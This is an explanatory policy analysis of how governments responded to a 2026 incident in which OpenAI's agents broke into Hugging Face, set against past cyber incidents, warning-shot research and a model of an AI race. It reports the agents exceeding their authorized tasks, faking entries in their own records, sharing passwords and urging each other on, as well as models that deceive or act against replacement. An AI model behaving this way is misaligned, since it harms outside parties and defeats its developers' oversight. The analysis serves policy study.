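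The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act would limit AI development itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as the power to ban fully automated AI research. This would go much further than the response to the older cyber incidents. After NotPetya, Congress did not pass a bill to constrain the NSA's use of software flaws.

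Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but worry about its timetable. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If the bill became law on January 3, 2027, those later measures would take effect in July 2028, two years after the breach. Congress also cannot carry over bills from the old session, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January.

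In October, Politico obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but AI companies could pay them.

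In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. The June order against Anthropic supports this concern, because a demonstration of a few software flaws would probably not meet the proposed threshold. Anthropic could reply that the order was a mistake and that a clear threshold would prevent similar mistakes. The company says it has promoted the proposals behind the draft since June, so the July breach did not inspire them.

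### The laws that states had already passed

All the enacted American laws on frontier AI are state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers those of California, New York and Illinois, which require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. The governor of Illinois signed its law in July 2026, but the state's regular legislative session normally ends in May, so the breach probably had little effect on the law's contents.

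State attorneys general enforce the California and New York laws. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, compared with the $20 million penalty the Kill Switch Act would impose for one day of defying a shutdown order.

California law may have required OpenAI to report the breach to the state. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of the agents faked entries in their own records, but lawyers could disagree about whether that meets the rest of the definition. California keeps individual reports confidential, so the public may never learn how its officials interpreted the law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that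 how California applies the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Federal investigators and foreign governments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had opened the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported.

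The companies are legally required to answer subpoenas, but not the SI Force's requests. A subpoena does not establish that anyone broke the law, however, and the FTC's powers cover unfair or deceptive business practices. A judge had already rejected the SEC's attempt to use its powers to police SolarWinds' security. The FTC has broader authority over unfair practices, but it would still have to show that a law written to protect consumers covers a rogue agent's actions.

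Australia was responding to a separate incident, in which an OpenAI agent intruded into a Medicare portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the intrusion "completely unacceptable", although he thought its direct effects were minor. By November his government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to the Australian publication Information Age. OpenAI took about three months to report the intrusion, which made it easier to argue for stricter rules.

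The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under the original timetable, set two years before the breach, the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026. The duties apply to models that a company offers on the European market, so it is uncertain whether they cover an unreleased model. Like the MONITOR Act, the AI Act was designed around the sale of models and is poorly suited to an accident during testing.

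Some foreign governments also worried about American control over AI. Politico cited a July 22 Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. The temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June had shown foreign customers how quickly they could lose access. To them, the power that Lieu and Moran proposed might look like another risk of depending on American companies.

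### What the companies changed

OpenAI said in July that it was adding stronger protections to its training and tests. It later paused training. Reuters reported on September 28, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

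OpenAI's decision to give up a product launch is better evidence of a change than a promise to hire an auditor. Trouble staying within authorized tasks is also close to what went wrong in July. But the public does not know whether OpenAI would have released such a model before the breach, and OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The companies also gave outside assessors more access. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, which had helped investigate the breach, access similar to that of its own employees. In November, OpenAI agreed to host "embedded" assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can publish their findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements improve on the six-day investigation of the breach, but the assessors cannot order OpenAI to stop a test.

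Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, which gave him a reason to deny an incident, but there is no evidence that he was hiding one. The delay should not count as a direct response to the breach. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

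### Public opinion before and after July

Many Americans were worried about AI before the breach. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

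After the breach, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cited an NBC exit poll from the November midterms in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A Transformer poll published in early December found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down.

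These polls used different questions, so they cannot show whether the breach changed anyone's mind. To measure that, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question in June and August. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one afraid of rogue agents. Hickenlooper's letter mentions entry-level jobs, energy bills and farmers' water before catastrophic incidents, which may reflect what he heard from voters.

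The Gallup result suggests that lack of public support was not the main obstacle. More than a year before Congress failed to hold a vote, most people said they would accept slower development. The polls cannot show how many of them cared enough to base their vote on the issue, but the exit poll probably reflects a real increase in its importance.

### How much credit the breach deserves

Most of the important proposals existed by June. Trahan attributed her support for the bill that became the FRONTIER Act to Claude Mythos Preview, Moran had proposed incident reporting, and state legislators had already passed their laws. Other bills were prompted by different events. Representative Whitesides's office said the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, for example, was a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace AI development.

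The breach most clearly influenced the Kill Switch Act, which Lieu justified by citing both the breach and the government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But the sponsors had probably started work on the bill earlier, since two days is a short time to settle thresholds, penalties and the roles of three departments.

The effects of the breach are hard to separate from those of the disclosures that followed. By late September the public knew about cases at four companies, and both the ARI letter and the accord responded to a series of incidents, as Birkland's theory would predict. But OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to search its own records, so the breach partly explains why Anthropic found its cases. It had less to do with the disclosure of Google's cases, which came out because a newspaper asked. Johnson said on September 15, before the Google and Medicare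 disclosures, that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders, so the meeting that led to the accord was not a reaction to either disclosure.

The election was the main reason a vote in Congress became possible. In September, two months after the breach, Senate leaders had no bill they were willing to bring to the floor, but in November candidates for majority leader were promising to move one. The Democrats won for many reasons besides AI. They were already preparing proposals on developer liability and catastrophic risk in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors must have begun work before the votes were counted.

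The breach probably had its greatest effect on what later proposals covered. Before July, the debate in Washington was largely about what customers could do with a finished model, as in the June order against Anthropic. By December, a bipartisan draft proposed having the government check models before companies use them internally and making developers pay when their agents attack someone by accident. The breach was the best-known example of why either rule might be necessary.

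## What the cases have in common and where they differ

American pipeline companies had new legal duties 19 days after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. By December 5, 2026, 137 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the breach had led to no new federal duties for AI developers. The common explanations for such differences are how much damage an incident did, how visibly it disrupted daily life, whether a measure was ready, and whether there was an identifiable firm to regulate.

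In the table, a binding measure is a rule or order that someone had to obey, other than a sanction or a criminal sentence. Times run from when the public learned of the incident. The entries for surprise are rough judgments.

| Case | Damage | Visible disruption | Surprise | Who was blamed | Legal power in hand | Drafts or models ready | First binding measure | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
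| Morris worm, 1988 | $100,000 to $96 million (guesses) | Research centers | High | Robert Morris | To prosecute | No | None | Response team without powers |
| WannaCry, 2017 | About £92 million in England's NHS | Hospitals | Partial | North Korea, NSA | EU directive | Yes | UK regulations, 12 months (already due) | Regulations, new funding |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion (unverified) | Shipping, vaccine supply | Partial | Russia | Sanctions | PATCH Act | None | Insurance exclusions |
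| SolarWinds, 2020 | Spying on nine federal agencies | None | High | Russia, SolarWinds | Federal purchasing | Reporting law | Executive order, 5 months | Parts of the order |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million ransom, fuel shortages | Fuel queues | High for drivers | DarkSide, Colonial | TSA emergency power | Voluntary guidelines | TSA directive, 19 days | Directives, renewed yearly |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Stolen call records and wiretap data | None | Partial | China, carriers | Disputed | Unclear | FCC ruling, 4 months | Nothing binding |
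| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion to UnitedHealth in 2024 | Prescriptions, hospital payments | Partial | Criminals, UnitedHealth | Slow rulemaking | Update planned | None | Delayed proposal |
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | "A handful" of break-ins | None | Partial | China | Little | State laws | None | Anthropic's own changes |
| US water attacks, 2026 | Pumps stopped | Boil-water notice | Low | Iran (suspected) | Disputed | Withdrawn EPA instruction | None so far | Too early |
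| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | None | None | High | Nobody | Export controls | Parts of Biden's AI order | Executive order, 56 days | The order |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Four code repositories, cleanup | None | High | OpenAI | Little | FRONTIER Act draft | None so far | Too early |

### Size of damage

The amount of damage alone does not explain which cases led to federal action. NotPetya did the most financial damage of any case here, yet no federal rule followed. The Mythos announcement did no damage, and an executive order followed within two months. The 2025 espionage campaign fits the explanation best, because it did little damage that outsiders could measure and no federal rule followed.

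Official judgments of severity don't predict the response either. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?* (Ihme, Boling and colleagues, 2025) compares SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the government can class a cyber incident as "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, the economy or public health. Only SolarWinds got that label, so the attack that led to binding rules fastest was not officially significant. Ihme and colleagues use insurance filings to estimate the wider cost of SolarWinds at about $90 million, around 1% of the usual figure for NotPetya, although such filings don't include the value of stolen government secrets.

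Two data breaches that are not in the table offer a comparison. In 2005, a breach at ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, affected 163,000 consumers, and 22 states passed laws that year requiring companies to tell people when their data has been stolen (Roll Call, 2015). The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau, exposed the Social Security numbers of 145.5 million adults, nearly 900 times as many people. A year later, federal bills had "petered out", according to Axios' *After Equifax's mega-breach, nothing changed* (2018).

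This comparison is somewhat unfair to Equifax because 47 states already had notification laws by early 2015, which left less for states to do. Congress also failed to pass a general notification law after the ChoicePoint breach, even though that breach had helped make the case for one (Regan, 2009, *Federal Security Breach Notifications*). Whether states or Congress had to act seems to have mattered more than the number of victims.

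### Visible disruption of daily life

The Colonial Pipeline attack best supports this explanation. More than 10,000 gas stations ran out of fuel, according to Morrison Foerster's *TSA Requires Pipeline Operators to Meet Cybersecurity Requirements, Threatens Fines*. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, who helped investigate the attack, said in Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023) that "when you impact gas and meat, people really care". Ransomware hit the meat producer JBS a few weeks after Colonial. The White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the Colonial response, although the Department of Homeland Security had more of the relevant powers. Ihme and colleagues think it did so to get fuel moving, and complain that the responses to all three attacks they studied were shaped by the attacks' effects rather than their causes.

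An experiment by Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), reported in *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, helps explain why visible attacks matter. The researchers showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of attacks on national infrastructure. Exposure increased support for strict cybersecurity rules by making people feel more threatened. Those who saw a lethal attack tended to favor requiring the government to warn citizens about attacks, while those who saw a nonlethal one were more supportive of oversight. The effect on opinion is credible because the reports were assigned at random. But real attacks may affect opinion differently, and public support alone doesn't bring a policy to a vote.

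Visible disruption probably speeds up a government response where an agency can already act, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. SolarWinds is the clearest example of a response without it, because officials acted within five months even though almost nobody outside the affected organizations noticed a disruption. The water attacks disrupted people's water supplies, but no binding federal rule had followed by December.

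### A ready-made measure

Colonial Pipeline also fits this explanation best. TSA already had voluntary guidelines, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) pointed out that critics had a model for mandatory ones in the rules for the electric grid. Because the case fits several explanations, we can't use it to determine which is right. Two years after the attack, the experts Axios consulted were still unsure why it had led to so much change.

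TSA could regulate pipelines under a 2007 power that would have required public comment or a 2001 emergency power that did not, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. TSA used the emergency power to issue a directive within weeks of the incident, but the permanent rule, which does go through public comment, was still unfinished five years later. The agency, the industry and the incident were the same, so the legal route probably explains much of the difference in speed, although a permanent rule is also harder to write.

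However, legal authority has no effect until officials decide to use it. Parfomak and Jaikaran (2021) note in *Pipeline Cybersecurity* that TSA had held authority over pipeline security for two decades. Hackers began a campaign of intrusions against American gas pipeline operators in December 2011, and in 2019 the director of national intelligence warned that cyberattacks could shut pipelines down for days or weeks. TSA still kept its guidelines voluntary until drivers faced gasoline shortages.

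The PATCH Act counts against the explanation because it built on an existing policy and still failed. Britain, whose government had already committed to applying an EU directive, introduced new regulations on schedule. A bill that still needs a legislature's approval is much less ready than a power officials already have.

An incident can also get too much credit for a policy that was already planned. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) cites the 2025 attacks on the retailer Marks & Spencer and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover among the incidents that made reform urgent. One estimate put the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack at £1.9 billion. The government had announced the bill in July 2024, so these attacks may have helped its progress but cannot have prompted it.

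### An identifiable firm

The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports this explanation best. The Commerce Department only had to send one company a letter, whereas a rule for every developer would have taken much longer and given more companies a reason to object.

The Change Healthcare case suggests that having an identifiable firm to blame is not enough to bring new rules. It was clear which company had failed, and its parent's chief executive had to answer to Congress, but regulators had still imposed no new security duty by December 2026. Equifax was also easy to identify, and had failed to patch a flaw despite government warnings. Axios blamed federal inaction on a distracted new administration and political hostility to regulation, and reported that congressional staff had moved on to the misuse of Facebook data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. New York did impose cybersecurity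 rules on credit bureaus. Identifying the firm seems to lead to new rules mainly when a regulator already has power over it and wants to use that power.

The firm that can be identified after a cyberattack is usually the victim, so regulating it means requiring other potential victims to protect themselves better. In the Hugging Face incident, however, OpenAI had built and run the agents that attacked, so rules aimed at the identifiable firm would apply to the maker of the technology. American lawmakers have been reluctant to regulate technology makers after cyber incidents.

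### Fast measures are easier to undo

None of the four explanations works alone, but the quickest measures all came from outside Congress. TSA, the FCC and two presidents issued the four that arrived within six months, using existing powers or, in the FCC's case, claiming to.

Officials can usually reverse measures that their predecessors adopted without Congress, as happened to the FCC's telecom ruling and some of the software requirements that followed SolarWinds. TSA's pipeline directives have lasted because the agency keeps renewing them. The incident-reporting law, CIRCIA, would be harder to repeal, but its requirements had not taken effect by November 2026. Mascellino reported that many companies and other commenters wanted CISA's rule implementing it to be narrower and less demanding.

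Elections also matter, and not only in the United States. The political scientist Vilpišauskas studied how Lithuania responded to cyberattacks attributed to Russia. Lithuania took a decade to build an adequate legal framework, partly because policymakers did not understand cybersecurity and responsibility was split between institutions. Russia's aggression against Ukraine in 2014 made cybersecurity a matter of national security, and parliamentary elections then created an opportunity for major reform in 2017 and 2018. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much larger shock but led only to operational changes, possibly because Lithuania had already done much of the work.

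Even a widely adopted, lasting law may not make anyone safer. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied the period from 2003 to 2018, when all 50 states and the District of Columbia passed such laws. Because states acted in different years, the researchers could compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that had not. They found no systemic evidence that the laws reduced breaches or led companies to compete on privacy. However, notification laws can also reveal breaches that companies would have hidden, which could mask a real improvement. Still, ChoicePoint looks much more successful when judged by the number of laws passed than by the number of breaches.

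### The Morris worm and the Hugging Face breach

Both incidents were accidents in which a program went further than its maker intended. Morris wanted a quiet worm that kept few copies on each machine, and OpenAI wanted its agents to attack only the programs set up for a test. Both makers underestimated what many copies would do together. Military network monitors in 1988 and OpenAI's on-call staff in 2026 also missed the importance of early signs. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general problem, since the early stages of a major cyber incident can be hard to tell from an ordinary one.

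Morris intended the break-ins but misjudged their effects, whereas OpenAI apparently did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face.

The damage also had different causes. The worm copied itself too often because of one instruction Morris wrote into its code, which anyone with the code could find and change. OpenAI's agents went against their instructions, and people can't trace that behavior to a single line of code.

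The difference affects how much hardening can help. The worm had a fixed set of ways into other machines, so administrators could stop it by closing them. Its copies did little together beyond checking for one another. OpenAI's agents found new flaws, shared passwords and persuaded one another to continue. Repairing the flaws they used at Hugging Face would stop that attack, but another group of agents might find a different way in.

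The Morris worm is therefore a good precedent for how experts and officials respond to an accident, but a poor one for preventing the next one. The first responses were similar in that the worm led to a response team with no authority and the Hugging Face breach was followed by an accord with no legal force. But in 1988 the government could also prosecute the person responsible, which may have made the matter feel settled.

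### When warning shots led to international agreements

The Option Space, a publication on AI geopolitics, studied when warning shots lead to international agreements. Its cases were the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the depletion of the ozone layer and the COVID-19 pandemic. It chose them because they are well documented, fairly distinct and often mentioned in debates about AI governance, and because the amount of cooperation that followed varied. It then traced what was in place before each crisis.

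The study found that agreements were more likely when five conditions held:

- a capable international institution already existed
- the cause was clear
- the harm crossed borders
- governments' interests were aligned
- a solution was available

Chernobyl led to two binding conventions within five months, on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and on helping them respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was a member. The 2011 Fukushima accident was also rated at the maximum severity but led only to a nonbinding plan, which is further evidence that the size of an accident doesn't explain the response to it.

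The ozone case shows how much preparation a quick agreement can require. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and industry held off regulation for about a decade. By the time researchers discovered the ozone hole in 1985, the United Nations already had a forum for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

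Three Mile Island produced no treaty because the harm stayed in the United States. But American nuclear companies created a body to inspect one another's plants, and operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl. The Morris worm led to a response team that others copied in a similar way. Both examples suggest that a modest institution can become important in a later crisis.

Investigators who find the cause of a nuclear accident also know whom to regulate, because the operator of the failed reactor is responsible for its safety. In cyberattacks, the attacker and the party to regulate are often different. After NotPetya, for example, governments punished Russia but took no action against software makers. A breach that an AI carries out without human direction is more like a reactor accident, because the developer both built and ran the system that did the harm. But no international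 body for AI yet has both the technical expertise and the diplomatic standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986.

The Option Space drew its conditions from the same few cases they are supposed to explain, so it has not tested them on new ones. None of those cases is a cyberattack, though the paper suggests the 2007 attacks on Estonia for future work. It presents the conditions as a rough map, not a predictive model.

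### Few cases, mostly famous and American

With eleven cases and at least four explanations, almost any pattern could be a coincidence. The cases are also not independent. WannaCry and NotPetya used the same flaw within seven weeks, and officials responded to SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline during the same few months. More data will come slowly because, as Hodgson and colleagues point out, large cyber incidents with national consequences are rare.

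All the cases are well known, some partly because of the response to them. People might remember Colonial Pipeline less well if TSA had done nothing. Many prominent incidents lead to little change, and Axios joked in 2018 that cybersecurity averages one event a year that "changes everything", but that none of them does. A table of famous incidents leaves out serious attacks that have been forgotten and security rules that passed without any attack, so it probably exaggerates how often incidents lead to rules. Winterton's classification of American cyber incidents has a similar problem, because it uses cases that several respected sources had already called important.

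Only the WannaCry row mainly describes a response outside the United States. Some outcomes are more likely in the American system than elsewhere, because a Senate minority can block most bills and a new president can reverse many of the last one's decisions. In a parliamentary system, a government with a majority might pass a law more easily.

The 2026 rows could still change. A SolarWinds row written 137 days after that attack became public would also have read "none so far", because President Biden did not sign his executive order until about two weeks later.

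## Whether a severe attack would slow AI development or speed it up

The AI-enabled attacks and undirected breaches covered so far caused no known deaths. A worse one might close a region's hospitals for a week or cut off a city's water. Governments could respond by limiting AI development, paying for AI-based defenses, racing to build stronger AI than a rival state, or some combination of these. Of the three responses, only limits would clearly slow development.

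### How an attack could lead to each response

Limits on AI development are most likely if people blame the attack on the technology itself. Lawmakers could then require approval before a company trains or releases a model, or stop frontier training altogether. A worldwide stop would need a means of enforcement that does not exist yet. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt frontier AI development. They want researchers to study control over the specialized chips that frontier AI depends on as one tool for this. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks such a halt will eventually be necessary.

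Fear of another attack would lead hospitals and utilities to buy AI that finds flaws and detects intruders faster than people can. Part of the money would go to the companies that build frontier models, which could use it to train better ones. Those companies could also argue against any pause on the grounds that attackers' models might keep improving. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, but their main example is biological weapons, which seem much easier to use than to defend against. Software is easier to defend because defenders can copy a fix to every machine, although patching was slow after Claude Mythos Preview.

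If people blamed a rival state for a severe attack, that state's progress in AI would look like a military threat. The US government might then take over or combine the leading companies' work, and it would be reluctant to accept safety rules that slowed the work. Barnett and Scher describe a national project of this kind, in which the United States tries to build advanced AI first and then control its development worldwide, and they consider it unacceptably dangerous. An incident can encourage this thinking even if the rival had nothing to do with it. An American company's agents carried out the Hugging Face breach, but *Red Kraken*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, pairs the breach with a July speech by the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and treats both as reasons to improve American cyber defenses.

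### What officials did in exercises

The response may depend more on who is blamed than on how much damage the attack does. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, a research organization, ran in 2025 to test this. Current and former officials and policy researchers played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide.

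If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so an early mistake about the attacker could rule out the cooperation they would need later. Whoever was responsible, they favored hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. In every exercise, some players also argued that the country would need AI-based defenses.

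Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five kinds of plans that the players wanted, and none is a limit on AI development. This is only modest evidence that a severe attack would not lead to limits, because each exercise lasted two hours and concerned an emergency, not the laws Congress might pass afterward. But it suggests that limits would not be among the first measures officials sought.

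Senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a different obstacle in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a fictional AI model whose developer had government funding. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and working against a national asset. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards, and the government lost its initial leverage.

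### The verdict on infrastructure attacks

The paper that proposed the eight criteria for a successful warning shot applies them to an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure and concludes that people would certainly feel it. Visible disruption matters more here than technical skill or physical damage. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut power to about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and it made little lasting impression outside the security community.

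They doubted that such an attack would surprise anyone, because experts have warned about one for years and films have depicted it. It would change people's minds only if it were unusually severe or if AI played an unexpectedly large part. Attacks that worsened gradually would also fail their test of suddenness.

Their greatest doubt was whether an attack would cause a backlash against AI. If the attacker was a hostile state, the attack would probably come during a wider crisis, and the public would direct its anger at that state. Other people would conclude that they needed AI to defend themselves. The writers accepted that this could change if the disruption lasted long enough for people to suspect that AI-based defense was not working.

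This conclusion seems right for attacks that people direct. The public blamed Iran, and almost never AI developers, for the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. But the paper leaves fully autonomous rogue AI for later research, so its conclusion does not cover a breach that no one directed. Without a foreign attacker, people would be more likely to blame the developer. Even then, some would ask for more AI, as Hugging Face's chief executive did in July.

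### Why fear of catastrophe might not stop a race

Suppose an attack did convince two rival governments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this alone would not stop them from racing. The model has two players and four quantities:

- *V* is the value of advanced AI to whoever deploys it first.
- *p* is the probability that the AI is safe.
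- *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.
- *I* is the cost of deploying the AI.

In the simplest version the winner takes everything. The leader gains *V* if the AI is safe, suffers *D* if it is not, and pays *I* either way. The follower gains nothing but suffers the same catastrophe:

Leader's expected payoff = *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower's expected payoff = −(1 − *p*)*D*

A player prefers to go first if the leader's payoff is higher:

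*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* > −(1 − *p*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same on both sides, so it cancels:

*pV* > *I*

The decision no longer depends on *D*. Suppose *V* is 60, *p* is 0.5, *D* is 100 and *I* is 10. The leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and the follower expects −50. Going first has a negative expected payoff, but it is 20 better than letting the rival go first. If a disaster persuades both players that *D* is 200, their expected payoffs fall to −80 and −100, and going first is still 20 better.

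A player with no rival would deploy only if the leader's payoff were above zero, which requires *V* to be above 120 when *D* is 100. Two rivals will race once *V* passes 20. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose. When *D* rises to 200, the region extends from 20 to 220, so a greater danger produces more cases in which racing is a mistake.

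### Testing the assumption that both sides lose equally

Tan assumes that a catastrophe would cost both players the same amount, and leaves unequal costs for later work. If the leader would lose *D*₁ and the follower *D*₂, the condition for going first becomes

*pV* > *I* + (1 − *p*)(*D*₁ − *D*₂)

Now the difference between the two losses matters. If the leader would lose 150 and the follower 100, leading is 5 worse than following, so neither player wants to lead. Equal losses are plausible for human extinction but not for most cyberattacks. If an American company's agents shut down American hospitals, the United States would suffer far more than China, which gives it a reason to be careful, though it would have less reason if it expected most of the harm to fall abroad.

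Players may also disagree about whose AI is safer. Suppose each gives its own AI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 30% chance. Going first is then better than following by 40 when *D* is 100 and by 60 when *D* is 200. A warning shot would make both sides race harder, each believing it was protecting the world from the other. Tan points out that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified competing partly by citing doubts about their rivals.

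A warning can also change *p*, which does not cancel out. Tan discusses warning shots mainly as evidence about *D*, but a breach like the one at Hugging Face is more directly evidence that developers cannot control their models. If it lowered both players' estimate of *p* from 0.5 to 0.1, *pV* would fall to 6, less than the cost of deploying, and neither would want to go first. This effect would be weak if the prize were enormous compared with the cost, as many people in the industry believe it is.

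The model also assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, each would get zero, which is better than −30. With *D* at 20, a player would gain by breaking a mutual pause, but with *D* at 100 it would lose. A disaster could therefore make a pause worth keeping, provided each side could check that the other was keeping it. Tan accepts that monitoring could calm the early part of a race, but expects a sprint near the end, when the trailing country sees that it is about to lose.

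The example also assumes that the winner takes everything. If the follower is sure of a third of the prize, the advantage of going first disappears. In another exercise in the *Infinite Potential* series, players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Persuading leaders that they could survive coming second might therefore slow a race more than persuading them that AI is dangerous.

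### Why liability would change the result

A penalty *P* that only the deploying player has to pay does not cancel. If the player owes it when the AI proves unsafe, the condition for going first becomes

*pV* > *I* + (1 − *p*)*P*

In the example, any penalty above 40 stops the race. Tan sets the ideal penalty at twice *D*, because a decision-maker who cared about both players would count the harm to each.

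Nobody could pay damages of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and the courts might not survive to collect them. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. A deposit smaller than those damages would still discourage some unsafe deployments. The damages from a disaster that people would survive, such as a long failure of critical infrastructure, are finite, and a regulator could at least try to estimate them.

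A severe attack could slow the race by leading to a liability law, even if fear alone would not. Tan makes the same exception for warning shots that cause governments to change the payoffs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported that experts at its roundtables thought existing liability rules often reward building up risk. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers pay when their models harm outsiders. But an American law would mostly bind American companies, and no authority can fine both the United States and China. Liability is therefore a better answer to a race between companies than to one between governments.

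### Whether to wait for a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, doubt that a shock would bring a competent response. Their main example is COVID-19. Researchers still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses deadlier or more infectious. In August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

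They also doubt that AI companies could learn the right lesson. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and change the design. AI companies cannot trace a model's behavior to a faulty part, so they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare. For example, OpenAI could say only that its training might have contributed to the July breach.

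Some people who are just as worried about AI think that no disaster is needed to build support for limits. They note that concern has grown quickly since the start of 2026 and that job losses could also create support. They consider the usual comparisons with past disasters misleading because politicians could wait for most disasters without risking their own lives, while an AI catastrophe could kill them too. They also point out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

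The nuclear example supports only part of this argument. Governments recognized the danger early, but they responded by building the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union later claimed to want disarmament but could not agree on terms. The June order against Anthropic is better evidence that governments can act without a disaster, although it did not limit training.

Others expect warnings to come and think people's response will depend on preparation. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expected to be replaced might attempt something before it was capable of succeeding. Models are also much better at some tasks than others and could overestimate their abilities. The public could respond well or badly to such a failure, so it is worth planning the response before panic and self-interest take over. Smith and colleagues similarly expect American policy on advanced AI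 to develop mostly through crises.

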